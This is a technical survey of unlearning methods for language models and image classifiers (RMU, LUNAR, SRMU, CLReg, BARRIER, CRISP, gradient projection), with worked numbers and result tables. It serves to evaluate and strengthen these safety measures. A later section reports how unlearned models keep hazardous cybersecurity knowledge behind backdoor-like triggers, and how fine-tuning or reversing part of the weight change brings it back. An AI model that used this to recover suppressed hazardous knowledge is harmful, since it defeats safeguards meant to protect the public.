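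Suppose a layer has only two activation values. A forget-set token has the activation (2, 1) and a retain-set token has (1, 2). With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target is (6, 8). The forget loss starts at (2 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 65, and the retain loss starts at zero. Now suppose training moves the forget activation to (5, 7) and the retain activation to (1.1, 2.2). The forget loss falls to 2 and the retain loss rises to 0.05. With λ = 100, the total loss is 2 + 5 = 7, down from 65. If the same weight change had moved the retain activation to (2, 3) instead, the retain loss would be 2 and the total would be 202, which is much worse than the initial 65. A large λ therefore favours weight changes that move the forget token's activation and hardly affect the retain token's.

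In this example the forget activation also grows from a length of 2.2 to 8.6, and this growth seems to be what makes RMU work. An earlier version of the method steered activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. The researchers tested its components and found that the benefit came from making the activations longer and that the novice-like direction was unnecessary. They suggest that later layers cannot process such large activations properly. The direction u also varies less than "random" suggests, since all its entries are positive and two independent draws therefore have a cosine of about 0.75.

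The researchers removed biological and cyber knowledge from Zephyr-7B with RMU and with two methods designed for image classifiers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 40.3 | 62.0 |
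| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 |

RMU reduced accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge to near chance, while MMLU accuracy fell by one point. Accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which the researchers had not tried to make the model forget, stayed at 45.8%. But accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell to chance, and accuracy on computer security questions fell by 20 points. The retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the retain loss did little to protect these subjects. The researchers had also assembled retain sets on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better with text unlike the forget set, because training on similar text restored the hazardous knowledge.

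The right value of the constant c depends on the size of the activations at the chosen layer. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that RMU works when c exceeds the length of the forget-set activations. Its Adaptive RMU therefore uses the target β‖h₀‖u, where ‖h₀‖ is the length of the original activation. The developer still has to search for β, but not for a separate c at every layer. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) tests another variant, Random Steering Vector, whose target is the original activation plus a random vector of length c. Unlike RMU's target, this one varies from token to token.

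### LUNAR: a target that produces a refusal

RMU's random target doesn't determine what the model outputs about the forgotten subject, and the output is often gibberish. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studies how the target vector affects the model's later behaviour, and describes ReVa, a version of RMU that uses a refusal vector to make the model more honest.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, developed LUNAR, which moves forget-set activations to a region where the model already says that it cannot answer. They collect reference prompts that produce this behaviour. These can be harmful requests that the model refuses, or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country. The redirection vector is a difference of averages at one layer:

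r = average of h₀ over the reference prompts − average of h₀ over the forget set

The target is h₀(x) + r for a forget-set input x, and h₀(x) for a retain-set input. One squared-error loss covers both cases:

L = average of ‖h(x) − target(x)‖²

The update changes a single matrix, the output matrix W_out of one feed-forward layer. Everything before this matrix stays as it was, so finding the new weights is a linear regression with an exact solution:

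W = (HᵀH + κI)⁻¹ HᵀA

Each row of H is an input to the matrix, each row of A is the output the matrix should now produce for that input, and κ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Inverting a matrix of this size takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues use gradient descent in practice. They choose the layer where the model's replies most resemble a plain admission of ignorance and least resemble a warning about dangerous content. In Llama-2-7B, this was layer 19.

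The main results come from TOFU and PISTOL, a set of questions about fictional contracts. The measure is ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's reply. All figures are for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | PISTOL, forget set | PISTOL, retain set | TOFU, forget set | TOFU, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.341 | 1.000 | 0.317 | 0.987 |
| DPO | 0.200 | 0.890 | 0.080 | 0.871 |
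| RMU | 0.575 | 0.885 | 0.615 | 0.797 |
| LUNAR | 0.007 | 0.922 | 0.109 | 0.898 |

DPO here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" answers. LUNAR was clearly better than DPO on PISTOL, but the two performed almost equally on TOFU.

By the measure in the table, LUNAR forgot far more than the retrained model, which still scored 0.341 on PISTOL. A retrained model has learned from the other contracts what such answers look like, so its guesses share some words with the correct answers. Shen and colleagues regard such guesses as a fault. Their standard is a base model that has never seen the contracts and states this in its responses. LUNAR's low scores are good by that standard, but they don't mean it matches retraining.

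RMU did badly partly because it was designed for a retain set that differs from the forget set, and here both consist of nearly identical contracts. In a search over its settings on Llama-2-7B, one configuration that cut the forget-set score to 0.08 also reduced the retain-set score to 0.51.

### SRMU: a target weighted by feature

Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (SRMU) pushes hardest on the entries of the activation, or features, that are more active on the forget set. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, average the activations at one layer over the forget set to get v_f, and over the retain set to get v_r. The version that worked best scores feature i by

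I_i = log(1 + v_f,i / (v_r,i + ε))

and then divides all the scores by the largest, so that they end at one. The target is c V ⊙ I, where each entry of V is +1 or −1 at random. The retain term is the same as in RMU, and the update changes only the target layer.

With the activations from the earlier example, v_f = (2, 1) and v_r = (1, 2), the two scores are 1.10 and 0.41, or 1 and 0.37 after scaling. If V = (1, −1) and c = 10, the target is (10, −3.7). The method therefore pushes mostly on the first feature, which is stronger on the forget set.

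A feature with a score of zero has a target of zero, so the loss still pulls it away from its old value. This probably does little harm, because average WMDP accuracy only fell from 54.8% to 53.9% when Chen and colleagues set the whole target to zero. That result also fits the finding that RMU depends on making activations larger.

They tested the method on Zephyr-7B with two kinds of retain set. One was WikiText, and the other came from the same field as the forget set, so the two shared vocabulary, with 21% of single words overlapping in biology and 28% in cybersecurity.

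| Method | WMDP average, WikiText | MMLU, WikiText | WMDP average, same field | MMLU, same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 |

SRMU was only slightly better than RMU with WikiText as the retain set. With the same-field retain set, it lowered the score on hazardous questions by about seven points more than RMU did, at a similar MMLU score. Chen and colleagues conclude that SRMU remains effective under high entanglement. It was more effective than RMU, but the model still scored almost 13 points above guessing on hazardous questions and had lost six points on MMLU.

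It is less clear which part of SRMU is responsible for its results. Replacing the ±1 vector with RMU's kind of random vector changed MMLU and WMDP accuracy by less than half a point each. Removing the feature scores reduced MMLU accuracy to 51.7% and WMDP accuracy to 25.0%. No feature score exceeds one, so removing them also makes the push stronger, which could explain some of the damage. A vector with every entry at +1 reduced MMLU accuracy to 28.8%, although RMU's vector also has only positive entries. The vector's direction may therefore matter more than the work on RMU suggested.

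### CLReg: pushing away from the retain set

The targets in RMU and LUNAR do not depend on where the retain-set activations lie. Contrastive methods instead push forget-set and retain-set activations apart directly, on the assumption that entanglement causes collateral damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this assumption in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by varying the model while holding the data and unlearning methods constant. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using SGTM, which reserves some weights for biology, for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. They did not delete the reserved weights. The more training steps used SGTM, the further apart the model's activations for biology and for other subjects were.

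They then unlearned biology from all six models and compared them once each model's loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. Under RMU, the most entangled model suffered about four times as much damage on the retain set as the most disentangled ones. A weighted form of gradient ascent gave a similar ratio, but a method that drives the weights away from their original values gave a ratio of only 1.3. These results show that the starting model can greatly affect the damage, but SGTM also concentrates biology in particular weights, so differences in activations may not explain the whole effect.

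Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, try to produce this separation in a finished model. Their method, CLReg, averages the last layer's activations over the tokens of each text. It compares a forget-set text f with a paraphrase of it, f⁺, and with a retain-set text r. If s is the cosine similarity, the contrastive loss is

L_CL = average over pairs (f, r) of −2τ log σ([s(f, f⁺) − s(f, r)] / τ)

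where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and τ is a positive constant. The loss is low when f is much closer to its own paraphrase than to the retain-set text. With τ = 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9 between f and f⁺, the loss is 0.60 if s(f, r) is 0.8, and falls to 0.22 if s(f, r) is 0.2. For a single retain-set text, each step moves f in the direction f⁺ − r, towards its paraphrase and away from r. Cosine similarity ignores length, so CLReg cannot reduce its loss simply by making activations larger, as RMU does.

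CLReg is an addition to other unlearning methods. The full objective is

L = α L_r + γ L_f + λ L_CL

where L_f and L_r come from the method it accompanies. It adds no restriction on which weights may change and increases training time on TOFU by 34% to 49%.

Tang and Khanna added CLReg to five methods and tested each on five combinations of model and benchmark. The combined score for forgetting and retention rose in all 25 cases. The best results came from adding CLReg to SimNPO. On TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised SimNPO's score from 0.774 to 0.813, compared with 0.704 for RMU, and improved both forgetting and model utility. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP with Zephyr-7B, SimNPO with CLReg scored 0.674, about the same as RMU's 0.677.

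Other measures were less consistent. For SimNPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, TOFU's forget quality rose from 0.0000045 to 0.0023, so the test still clearly distinguished the model from a retrained one. On Llama-3.2-3B, adding CLReg to gradient ascent with a retain loss raised forget quality from almost zero to 0.52. For SimNPO on the smaller model, a privacy score based on membership inference (zero is ideal) moved from −62 to −4. On the larger model it moved from −49 to +55, slightly farther from zero than before.

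CLReg also had a tuning advantage, because Tang and Khanna first tuned each method alone and then searched over additional settings for the contrastive loss. The extra tuning is unlikely to explain all the gains, since 14 of 16 configurations in a separate test did better than the same methods without CLReg.

To check whether the activations had separated, they used the measure

E = (spread of the retain set + spread of the forget set) / (d_r² + d_f²)

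where spread is the average squared distance from a set's own mean, and d_r and d_f are the distances of the two means from the overall mean. A lower value means less entanglement. For SimNPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, E fell from 20.2 to 5.9 when they added CLReg. In their plots, the retain-set activations kept roughly the same size and shape while the forget-set activations spread far beyond them.

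### BARRIER: protected regions in place of a retain loss

A retain loss holds activations in place only for examples in the retain set. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a penalty that covers whole regions of activation space, and applies it mainly to image classifiers and image generators.

The method finds the k directions along which forget-set activations vary most at a chosen layer, then measures each activation's coordinates along these directions from the forget-set mean. The "forget box" runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the forget set's coordinates in each direction. Two protected boxes extend from its lower and upper corners to the edges of the combined range of the forget and retain sets.

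When training changes the layer's weights by ΔW and its bias by Δb, the output for an input x changes by

(ΔW μ + Δb) + ΔW_f z + ΔW_r z_r

where ΔW_f is the effect of ΔW along the k directions, and ΔW_r and z_r cover all the others. BARRIER penalises the first part because it shifts every input equally. It penalises the last part because it affects directions in which the forget set varies little. For the middle part, it uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, to find the largest and smallest possible change over each protected box.

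For example, if the weight change along one direction is 0.1 and the protected box runs from z = −5 to z = −2, the output changes by between −0.5 and −0.2 over the box. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these two endpoints, 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Miksa and colleagues prove that the squared change never exceeds this sum anywhere in the box, even where the developer has no data.

BARRIER leaves the forget box out of the penalty, but an edit can still change outputs outside that box. The layer is linear, so a weight change of 0.1 alters the output by at most 0.2 inside a forget box from −2 to 2, and by up to 0.5 in the protected box. Any penalty strong enough to prevent changes outside the forget box also limits the change inside it. Miksa and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, which the weight of the penalty controls. With several directions, each protected box covers only a corner,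 where all the coordinates are below the forget set's range or all are above it. For other activations, they prove a bound that weakens with distance from μ.

BARRIER uses random labelling to make the model forget, as SalUn does, and replaces the usual retain loss with its penalty. Training therefore needs retain-set examples only to set the outer edges of the protected boxes, and a fixed margin can set those edges instead. The developer can attach the penalty to any linear layer. On Tiny-ImageNet with a vision transformer, BARRIER removed the target class completely and kept retain accuracy above 90%. On the image generator Flux.1, it left the fewest detectable nude images of the methods compared, and the pictures still matched their captions as well as the original model's did.

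### CRISP: suppressing selected features

A single entry of an activation vector often responds to several unrelated concepts, which limits how selective a method like SRMU can be. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It computes

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

where a contains the strengths of the features, σ sets most of them to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Many features correspond to a concept that a person can recognise. Earlier methods suppressed features while the model was running, so anyone with the weights could simply switch the suppression off. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, instead train the model so that it no longer activates them.

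CRISP selects the k features whose number of active tokens in the forget set most exceeds the number in the retain set. From these it keeps the ones whose total strength on the forget set, divided by their total strength on the retain set, is above a threshold. The forget loss is

L_f = average over forget-set tokens and selected features of a_i(t) + ρ ā(t)

where a_i(t) is the strength of feature i for token t, ā(t) is the average strength of all features for that token, and ρ is a constant. The retain loss is RMU's, applied at several layers. A third term holds the last layer's activations in place on 20 harmless sentences about the subject, to keep the model fluent. Training changes only low-rank adapters.

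The experiments used two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, that already had public autoencoders. The researchers tried 200 settings for every method and chose among them using separate questions, so CRISP had no tuning advantage. The table gives the results for biology, where high-school and college questions test retained biology. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | Retained biology | MMLU | Fluency |
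|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no unlearning | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Llama, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma, no unlearning | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP's main advantage over RMU was that it preserved more knowledge of ordinary biology, scoring about six points higher on each model. It still made both models noticeably less fluent about the subject. The gains were smaller for cybersecurity. Ashuach and colleagues combine their measures into an overall score, and CRISP beats RMU on it every time. But on cybersecurity with Gemma, the original model scored 52.6 and CRISP scored 49.0, so by this measure not unlearning at all was better than using CRISP.

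### Three meanings of separation

Researchers use "separation" to mean moving forget-set activations away from their old values, moving them away from retain-set activations, or making them uninformative. A method can achieve one of these outcomes and fail at another.

Suppose two retain-set activations are at (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the activations for two forget-set questions are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The answer is yes for the question at (0, 1) and no for the other, so the second coordinate encodes the answer. The table shows four possible edits, with entanglement calculated using Tang and Khanna's formula.

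| Edit to the forget set | New activations | Distance moved | Distance to nearest retain activation | Entanglement | Answer readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Shift right | (4, 1), (4, −1) | 4 | 0 | Infinite | Yes |
| Shift left | (−6, 1), (−6, −1) | 6 | 10 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Merge near the retain set | (4, 0), (4, 0) | 4.1 | 1 | Infinite | No |
| Merge far from the retain set | (−6, 0), (−6, 0) | 6.1 | 10.0 | 0.02 | No |

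Shifting right changes the forget-set activations but makes them coincide with the retain-set activations. Shifting left reduces entanglement by 84%, but a linear probe could still recover every answer. Merging the two questions near the retain set removes the answer from the activations but does not separate the forget set from the retain set.

LUNAR's target adds the same vector to every forget-set activation, so a model that met the target exactly would preserve all the differences between those activations. Shen and colleagues report that at the last layer of Llama-2-7B, forget-set activations moved by an average of 0.052 and retain-set activations by 0.001. These averages measure only how far each set moved from its old position, though the researchers present them as evidence that the two sets are separate. Their plots of the activations are more relevant because they show both sets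 together.

RMU resembles merging the forget-set activations at a point far from the retain set, because it gives every forget-set token the same target. If training reached that target exactly, the activations at the layer where it is applied would no longer distinguish one forgotten fact from another, though an observer could easily tell that the input came from the forget set. In practice the loss does not reach zero, and the remaining differences between activations may still carry information.

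CLReg's loss acts directly on the distance between forget-set and retain-set activations, but it doesn't make the activations of different forget-set texts resemble one another. Answers may therefore still be readable from the activations even when entanglement is low. CRISP comes closest to targeting the information itself, but only in the features it selects. Some of the information may also lie outside the autoencoder's features, because its reconstruction is imperfect.

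## Does separating activations remove the information or hide it?

An image classifier retrained without the forgotten class isn't trained to group pictures of that class together. If it never learned the label "aeroplane", it may place some aeroplanes near birds, some near ships and others near trucks. A method that pushes the forgotten class into its own region groups those pictures together, which may make the class easier to pick out than it would be after true removal.

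### Clusters in image classifiers

The silhouette score measures how clearly a class forms a cluster of its own. For one picture, let a be its average distance from the other pictures of its class, and b its average distance from the pictures of the nearest other class. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a class is the average over its pictures. A value near one means a compact cluster far from the others. A negative value means that a typical picture lies closer to some other class than to its own.

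Habbati and colleagues computed this score for the forgotten class in their CIFAR-10 models, using cosine distance between the activations that enter the last layer. The original models scored about 0.6 to 0.7. SalUn scored 0.62, updates restricted to the early layers scored 0.56, and retrained models scored −0.09. SalUn therefore left the original cluster almost intact, although the models no longer predicted the class at all.

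SalUn's loss acts on outputs, so this result shows what remains after output suppression and doesn't directly test activation separation. The experiment also probably had a labelling fault that gave every example in a class the next label in the list, which may have helped keep the cluster together. Neither problem affects the retrained model's score of −0.09, which gives a target for how activations should be arranged. A method that increases the distance between the forget set and the retain set moves activations away from that target.

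A low silhouette score does not prove removal either. In most cases, the linear probe could still identify the forgotten class in the same retrained models, because images can be scattered among other classes and still lie on one side of a linear boundary in a 512-dimensional space.

The score also doesn't measure how much can be read from the activations about individual members of the forget set. In the earlier example, the two forget-set questions are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the second coordinate encodes the answer, and the two retain-set activations are at (4, 1) and (4, −1). Using straight-line distance, the forget set has a silhouette of 0.53. Shifting it six units to the left raises the score to 0.80 and leaves both answers readable. Merging both questions at (−6, 0) raises the score to 1 and makes the answers unreadable. Shifting the questions onto the retain set lowers the score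 to −0.5, which resembles retraining, but both answers are still readable.

How much it matters that separated activations remain recognizable depends on what the developer wants to remove. In class removal, the class itself is the information, so a forgotten class that still stands apart from the others has not been removed. For hazardous knowledge, it does little harm if an observer can tell that a question concerns virology, as long as the model can no longer answer it. With a deletion request, the sensitive fact may be that a particular record was in the training data, which separation could reveal.

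### Low entanglement and membership inference

Separation can expose the forget set in this last sense. For example, Tang and Khanna added CLReg, their contrastive loss, to methods that removed BBC articles from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Adding CLReg to SimNPO reduced entanglement between the forget and retain sets from 92.2 to 11.1. The privacy score, which is based on membership inference and is ideally zero, went from −91 to +89. When CLReg was added to gradient ascent with a retain loss, the privacy score went from −88 to almost +100.

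A large negative score means the forgotten articles still look like training data. A large positive score means the model has overshot, and the articles look less like training data than they would to a retrained model. Either error can reveal that the model was trained on the articles. Tang and Khanna attribute gradient ascent's result to the fixed weight they gave the contrastive loss, and report that a smaller weight moves the score through zero. When they removed the Harry Potter books instead, CLReg moved SimNPO's score from −31 to −21, a modest improvement. Overshooting is therefore avoidable, but a fall in entanglement doesn't show whether it has happened.

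Tang and Khanna dispute that a model's activations should stay close to those of a retrained model. They argue that deliberately reshaping activations can help unlearning. This position is reasonable when the goal is to make knowledge inaccessible, but harder to defend for a deletion request, where the retrained model defines the result the requester is owed.

### Knowledge that remained in public models

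In 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark* claimed that an unlearned model would lack hazardous knowledge even if a user jailbroke it, that is, used prompts to get past its refusals. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* then reported that a simple intervention on the activations of a model treated with RMU recovered much of that knowledge.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reported a wider test, covering 23 publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Some scored close to chance on the usual multiple-choice test. Shone and Dunlap then ranked the answer texts by probability instead. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still came first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

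Shone and Dunlap found two patterns behind the low scores. In the first, text about cybersecurity triggers noise inside the network. Infobae reports that, after unlearning, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to such text but stay weak on other subjects. Their output disrupts the calculation of the answer without erasing the information it uses. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test worked this way.

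In the second pattern, the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the output. This pattern appeared with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method that trains a model to withstand later fine-tuning. These methods strengthened neurons that were already active on every kind of text, by a factor of 3 to 50 for most methods and a factor of hundreds for TAR, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. The damage therefore extended to text on other subjects.

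The first pattern closely resembles RMU's training objective, which is large activations on hazardous text and unchanged activations on everything else. It also depends on separation, because a network can disrupt its own computation on a subject only if it can still detect that subject. The clearer the boundary between the forget set and the retain set, the more precise such a trigger can be.

Shone and Dunlap supported their account by intervening on the models. In several models, reversing a small part of the change brought some suppressed answers back to first place, whereas reversing randomly chosen parts had almost no effect. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, a partial reversal raised the share of questions with the correct answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. This recovery would be very unlikely if training had erased the knowledge.

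The figure of 14 in 23 models is imprecise. "Most questions" means more than half, so a model could lose nearly half of its correct rankings and still count among the 14. Some correct answers may also rank first because they are the most plausible sentence of the four, and the study had no retrained model for comparison to estimate how often this happens. The other nine models may still have the knowledge, since strong enough noise would also disrupt the ranking of answer texts. The study also did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

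An older experiment supports the same conclusion by a different method. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. According to 凤凰网, accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

Today's tests may explain why the best-scoring methods are the ones that hide knowledge. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a finished model may be unable to lose cybersecurity knowledge completely if that knowledge was missing from the forget set, and that a method which erased information might do badly on these tests. WMDP's questions cover a whole field, so a method that erased only the facts in its forget set would leave many of the answers intact, while one that reacts to the subject would lower the score on all of them.

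The problem is worse because a network usually spreads each fact over many neurons that also serve other purposes, so erasing the fact tends to damage useful abilities, as Inc. Russia explains in its account of the study. Shone and Dunlap suggest isolating dangerous knowledge during training instead, and Roland and colleagues developed modules to do this. Their results cover particular models and methods and don't prove that complete removal from a finished model is impossible.

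### Slower relearning after separation

If CLReg only moved information to a separate place, a little fine-tuning should bring it back as fast as before. Tang and Khanna tested this on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for 64 steps on 40 examples, a tenth of the forget set, and tracked how the probability of the forgotten answers recovered. They computed the area under this recovery curve, where a smaller area means slower relearning.

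SimNPO on its own recovered quickly, closing 53% of the gap to the model before unlearning within 32 steps. Adding CLReg reduced its area in all three runs, by an average of 0.101 (standard deviation 0.032). For gradient ascent with a retain loss, the area fell from 0.383 to 0.130, but for NPO it rose slightly, from 0.068 to 0.077.

Tang and Khanna explain that NPO barely relearned, which left no room for improvement. But its slow relearning also counts against a simple link between separation and durability, because plain NPO had the highest entanglement (25.1) of the NPO and SimNPO versions they measured on this model. It may have relearned slowly partly because it had forgotten less. In the main experiment, it still assigned the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.36, compared with 0.12 for SimNPO.

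A second experiment gives better evidence that separation itself has an effect. Tang and Khanna first trained the model for five epochs with only the contrastive loss and the retain loss, so nothing directly rewarded forgetting. They then ran an ordinary unlearning method for ten epochs without CLReg. The combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.771 with SimNPO and 0.704 with NPO, compared with 0.734 and 0.654 when the same methods ran for all fifteen epochs.

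The first stage also reduced extraction strength, a measure of how readily the model reproduces memorised text, from 0.89 to 0.43, while model utility fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. Separation alone therefore suppressed a good deal of memorised text, though complete unlearning methods reduced extraction strength on this model to between 0.03 and 0.12. Tang and Khanna conclude that CLReg slows relearning without preventing it, and that it makes removal by another method more durable but does not remove knowledge by itself.

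The choice of benchmark may make these results look stronger than they are, because the model learned TOFU's facts only in recent fine-tuning. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) excludes such benchmarks from its tests because unlearning may look more robust on recently inserted knowledge than on knowledge from pretraining.

### Suppression when users cannot change the weights

Some developers don't need to remove the knowledge. Blocking dangerous answers has some value even if the knowledge survives, as 凤凰网 concedes in its report on the Anthropic study, but how much depends on what an attacker can do.

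Sondej and colleagues distinguish attackers who can change a model's weights from those who can only send it text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights, and so can customers of a hosted model whose provider offers fine-tuning. Suppression is a weak defence against these attackers. After an open release, the developer also cannot repair a shallow edit in the copies people already hold. A provider that keeps the weights and offers no fine-tuning is better protected, because attackers can extract the hidden knowledge only through the model's replies, and the provider can correct a weakness once someone finds it.

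Suppression must still withstand prompting, and current methods often do not. In the leakage test by Gupta and colleagues, which only reworded the questions, RMU leaked almost as often as a model that had unlearned nothing. Suppression methods therefore need to be tested against determined questioning, because a low score on the benchmark's own questions is not enough to show that they work.

### Edits along shared directions

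Sondej and colleagues argue that unlearning is so often shallow because most methods change the network's response to features that the forget set shares with the retain set. In their account, this damages knowledge the model should keep, and fine-tuning easily undoes the change because it alters the response to the same features.

The argument starts from the form of a weight update. In a feed-forward layer, the update to a weight matrix is a sum over the tokens in the training text:

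ΔW = Σ g_t a_tᵀ

Here a_t is the activation entering the matrix for token t, and g_t is the gradient at its output. For any other input a, the output changes by ΔW a = Σ g_t (a_t · a). An update computed from the forget set therefore affects every input whose activation overlaps with forget-set activations.

Sondej and colleagues found the principal components of the forget-set activations to see where they overlap with the retain set. These components are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the forget-set activations vary along each. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with biological hazards as the forget set, the top 50 directions accounted for 36.4% of the retain set's variance. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was 30.5%. When the researchers mapped the directions to words, the top ones corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA" and to common words such as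 "the". Lower-ranked directions responded to specialised material.

The top groups of directions carried about four times as much retain-set variance per direction as the bottom groups. A weight change along a direction alters the output in proportion to the activation's coordinate along that direction, so the average squared change in retain-set outputs grows with the variance there. For weight changes of the same size, that average is roughly four times as large along a top direction as along a bottom one.

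Sondej and colleagues then measured how much of the weight change within the directions they analysed fell in the top 50. The share was between 33% and 41% for four existing unlearning methods, and 34% for a simulated attacker who fine-tuned the model on forget-set text for 50 steps. It was about 6% for RepSelect, which they designed to avoid the top directions.

One of their measurements complicates the claim that the top directions are shared. They report that the ratio of forget-set to retain-set variance falls from about four in the top group to 1.3 or 1.4 in the bottom group. Taken literally, this means the top directions are more specific to the forget set, and a ratio rule like SSD's would select them. The top directions are shared in the sense that the retain set also varies strongly along them, so editing them harms performance on the retain set.

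The overlap between the unlearning and attack updates is weak evidence of a cause by itself. Both updates come from similar text, and the formula for ΔW nearly guarantees that they concentrate where the activations vary most. Two updates can also lie in the same 50 directions without one reversing the other. RepSelect is a better test of the diagnosis because its update avoids those directions, and fine-tuning restored much less of what it suppressed.

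If the diagnosis is right, it may also help explain the triggers that Shone and Dunlap found. Directions that correspond to "virus" or "RNA" indicate the subject of a text but contain little of any particular fact. A method that acts mainly on such directions would train the model to behave differently whenever the subject comes up, but leave the specialised knowledge largely intact. This connection is a conjecture, because Sondej and colleagues analysed these directions with biological hazards as the forget set, whereas the 23 models had unlearned cybersecurity.

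### Which kind of separation each result concerns

The Anthropic study shows that moving activations away from their old values is not enough to remove the information. Neurons responded up to 100 times more strongly than before, yet the correct answer often still ranked first. RepSelect discusses the same kind of separation and adds that the direction of the movement matters, because fine-tuning easily reverses changes along the directions where the forget set varies most.

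Greater distance from the retain set makes a model less like a retrained one, according to the silhouette scores, but it can also make forgotten answers slower to return, according to CLReg's relearning test. A developer should give more weight to the silhouette scores if they must honour a deletion request, and to the relearning test if they want to obstruct misuse.

Separation removes information only when it makes the activations uninformative, and this kind of separation has the least evidence behind it. The most relevant tests are the ranking of answer texts and the linear probes on image classes, and in both, information usually survived. CLReg's slower relearning could mean that some information was removed, or only that the information became harder to recover with a short round of fine-tuning. To tell these apart in a language model, a researcher would have to train a probe to read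 the answers themselves from the activations, not just the subject, and compare its accuracy with the same probe's accuracy on a retrained model.

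## How does orthogonal gradient projection protect the retain set?

Most unlearning methods rely on a retain loss to repair the damage that forgetting causes. Orthogonal gradient projection tries to prevent that damage by removing the part of each forgetting step that would change the retain loss. It does not change how the forget loss is defined, so it does not determine whether the information is removed or only hidden.

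### The derivation

Suppose an update moves the weights from θ to θ + Δ. Taylor's theorem gives the retain loss at the new weights:

L_r(θ + Δ) = L_r(θ) + g_r · Δ + ½ Δᵀ C Δ + smaller terms

Here g_r is the retain gradient and C is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. Halving the step halves g_r · Δ but quarters the curvature term, so g_r · Δ dominates for short steps. A short step therefore leaves the retain loss almost unchanged if it is orthogonal to the retain gradient, that is, if g_r · Δ = 0.

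Gradient ascent takes the step Δ = η g_f, where g_f is now the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy on the forget set. This step usually has a component along g_r. Projection subtracts it:

g_f⊥ = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

The dot product of g_f⊥ with g_r is zero. A step along g_f⊥ still raises the forget loss, at a rate of g_f · g_f⊥ = ‖g_f⊥‖², unless g_f and g_r lie on the same line. For a forget loss that training minimises, the formula is the same but the step follows −g_f⊥.

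For example, a network with three weights might have a forget gradient g_f = (3, 1, 2) and a retain gradient g_r = (1, 1, 0). Per unit of step size, the raw ascent step raises the forget loss by 3² + 1² + 2² = 14 and the retain loss by 3 + 1 = 4. Since g_f · g_r = 4 and ‖g_r‖² = 2, projection subtracts (4/2) × (1, 1, 0) from the forget gradient, which leaves (1, −1, 2). This step raises the forget loss by 3 − 1 + 4 = 6 and the retain loss by 1 − 1 = 0. It changes all three weights, whereas a mask could only have frozen some of them.

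The projected step is also shorter than the raw step, with a length of √6 instead of √14. If it were rescaled to the same length, it would raise the forget loss about 65% as fast.

### Protecting several directions

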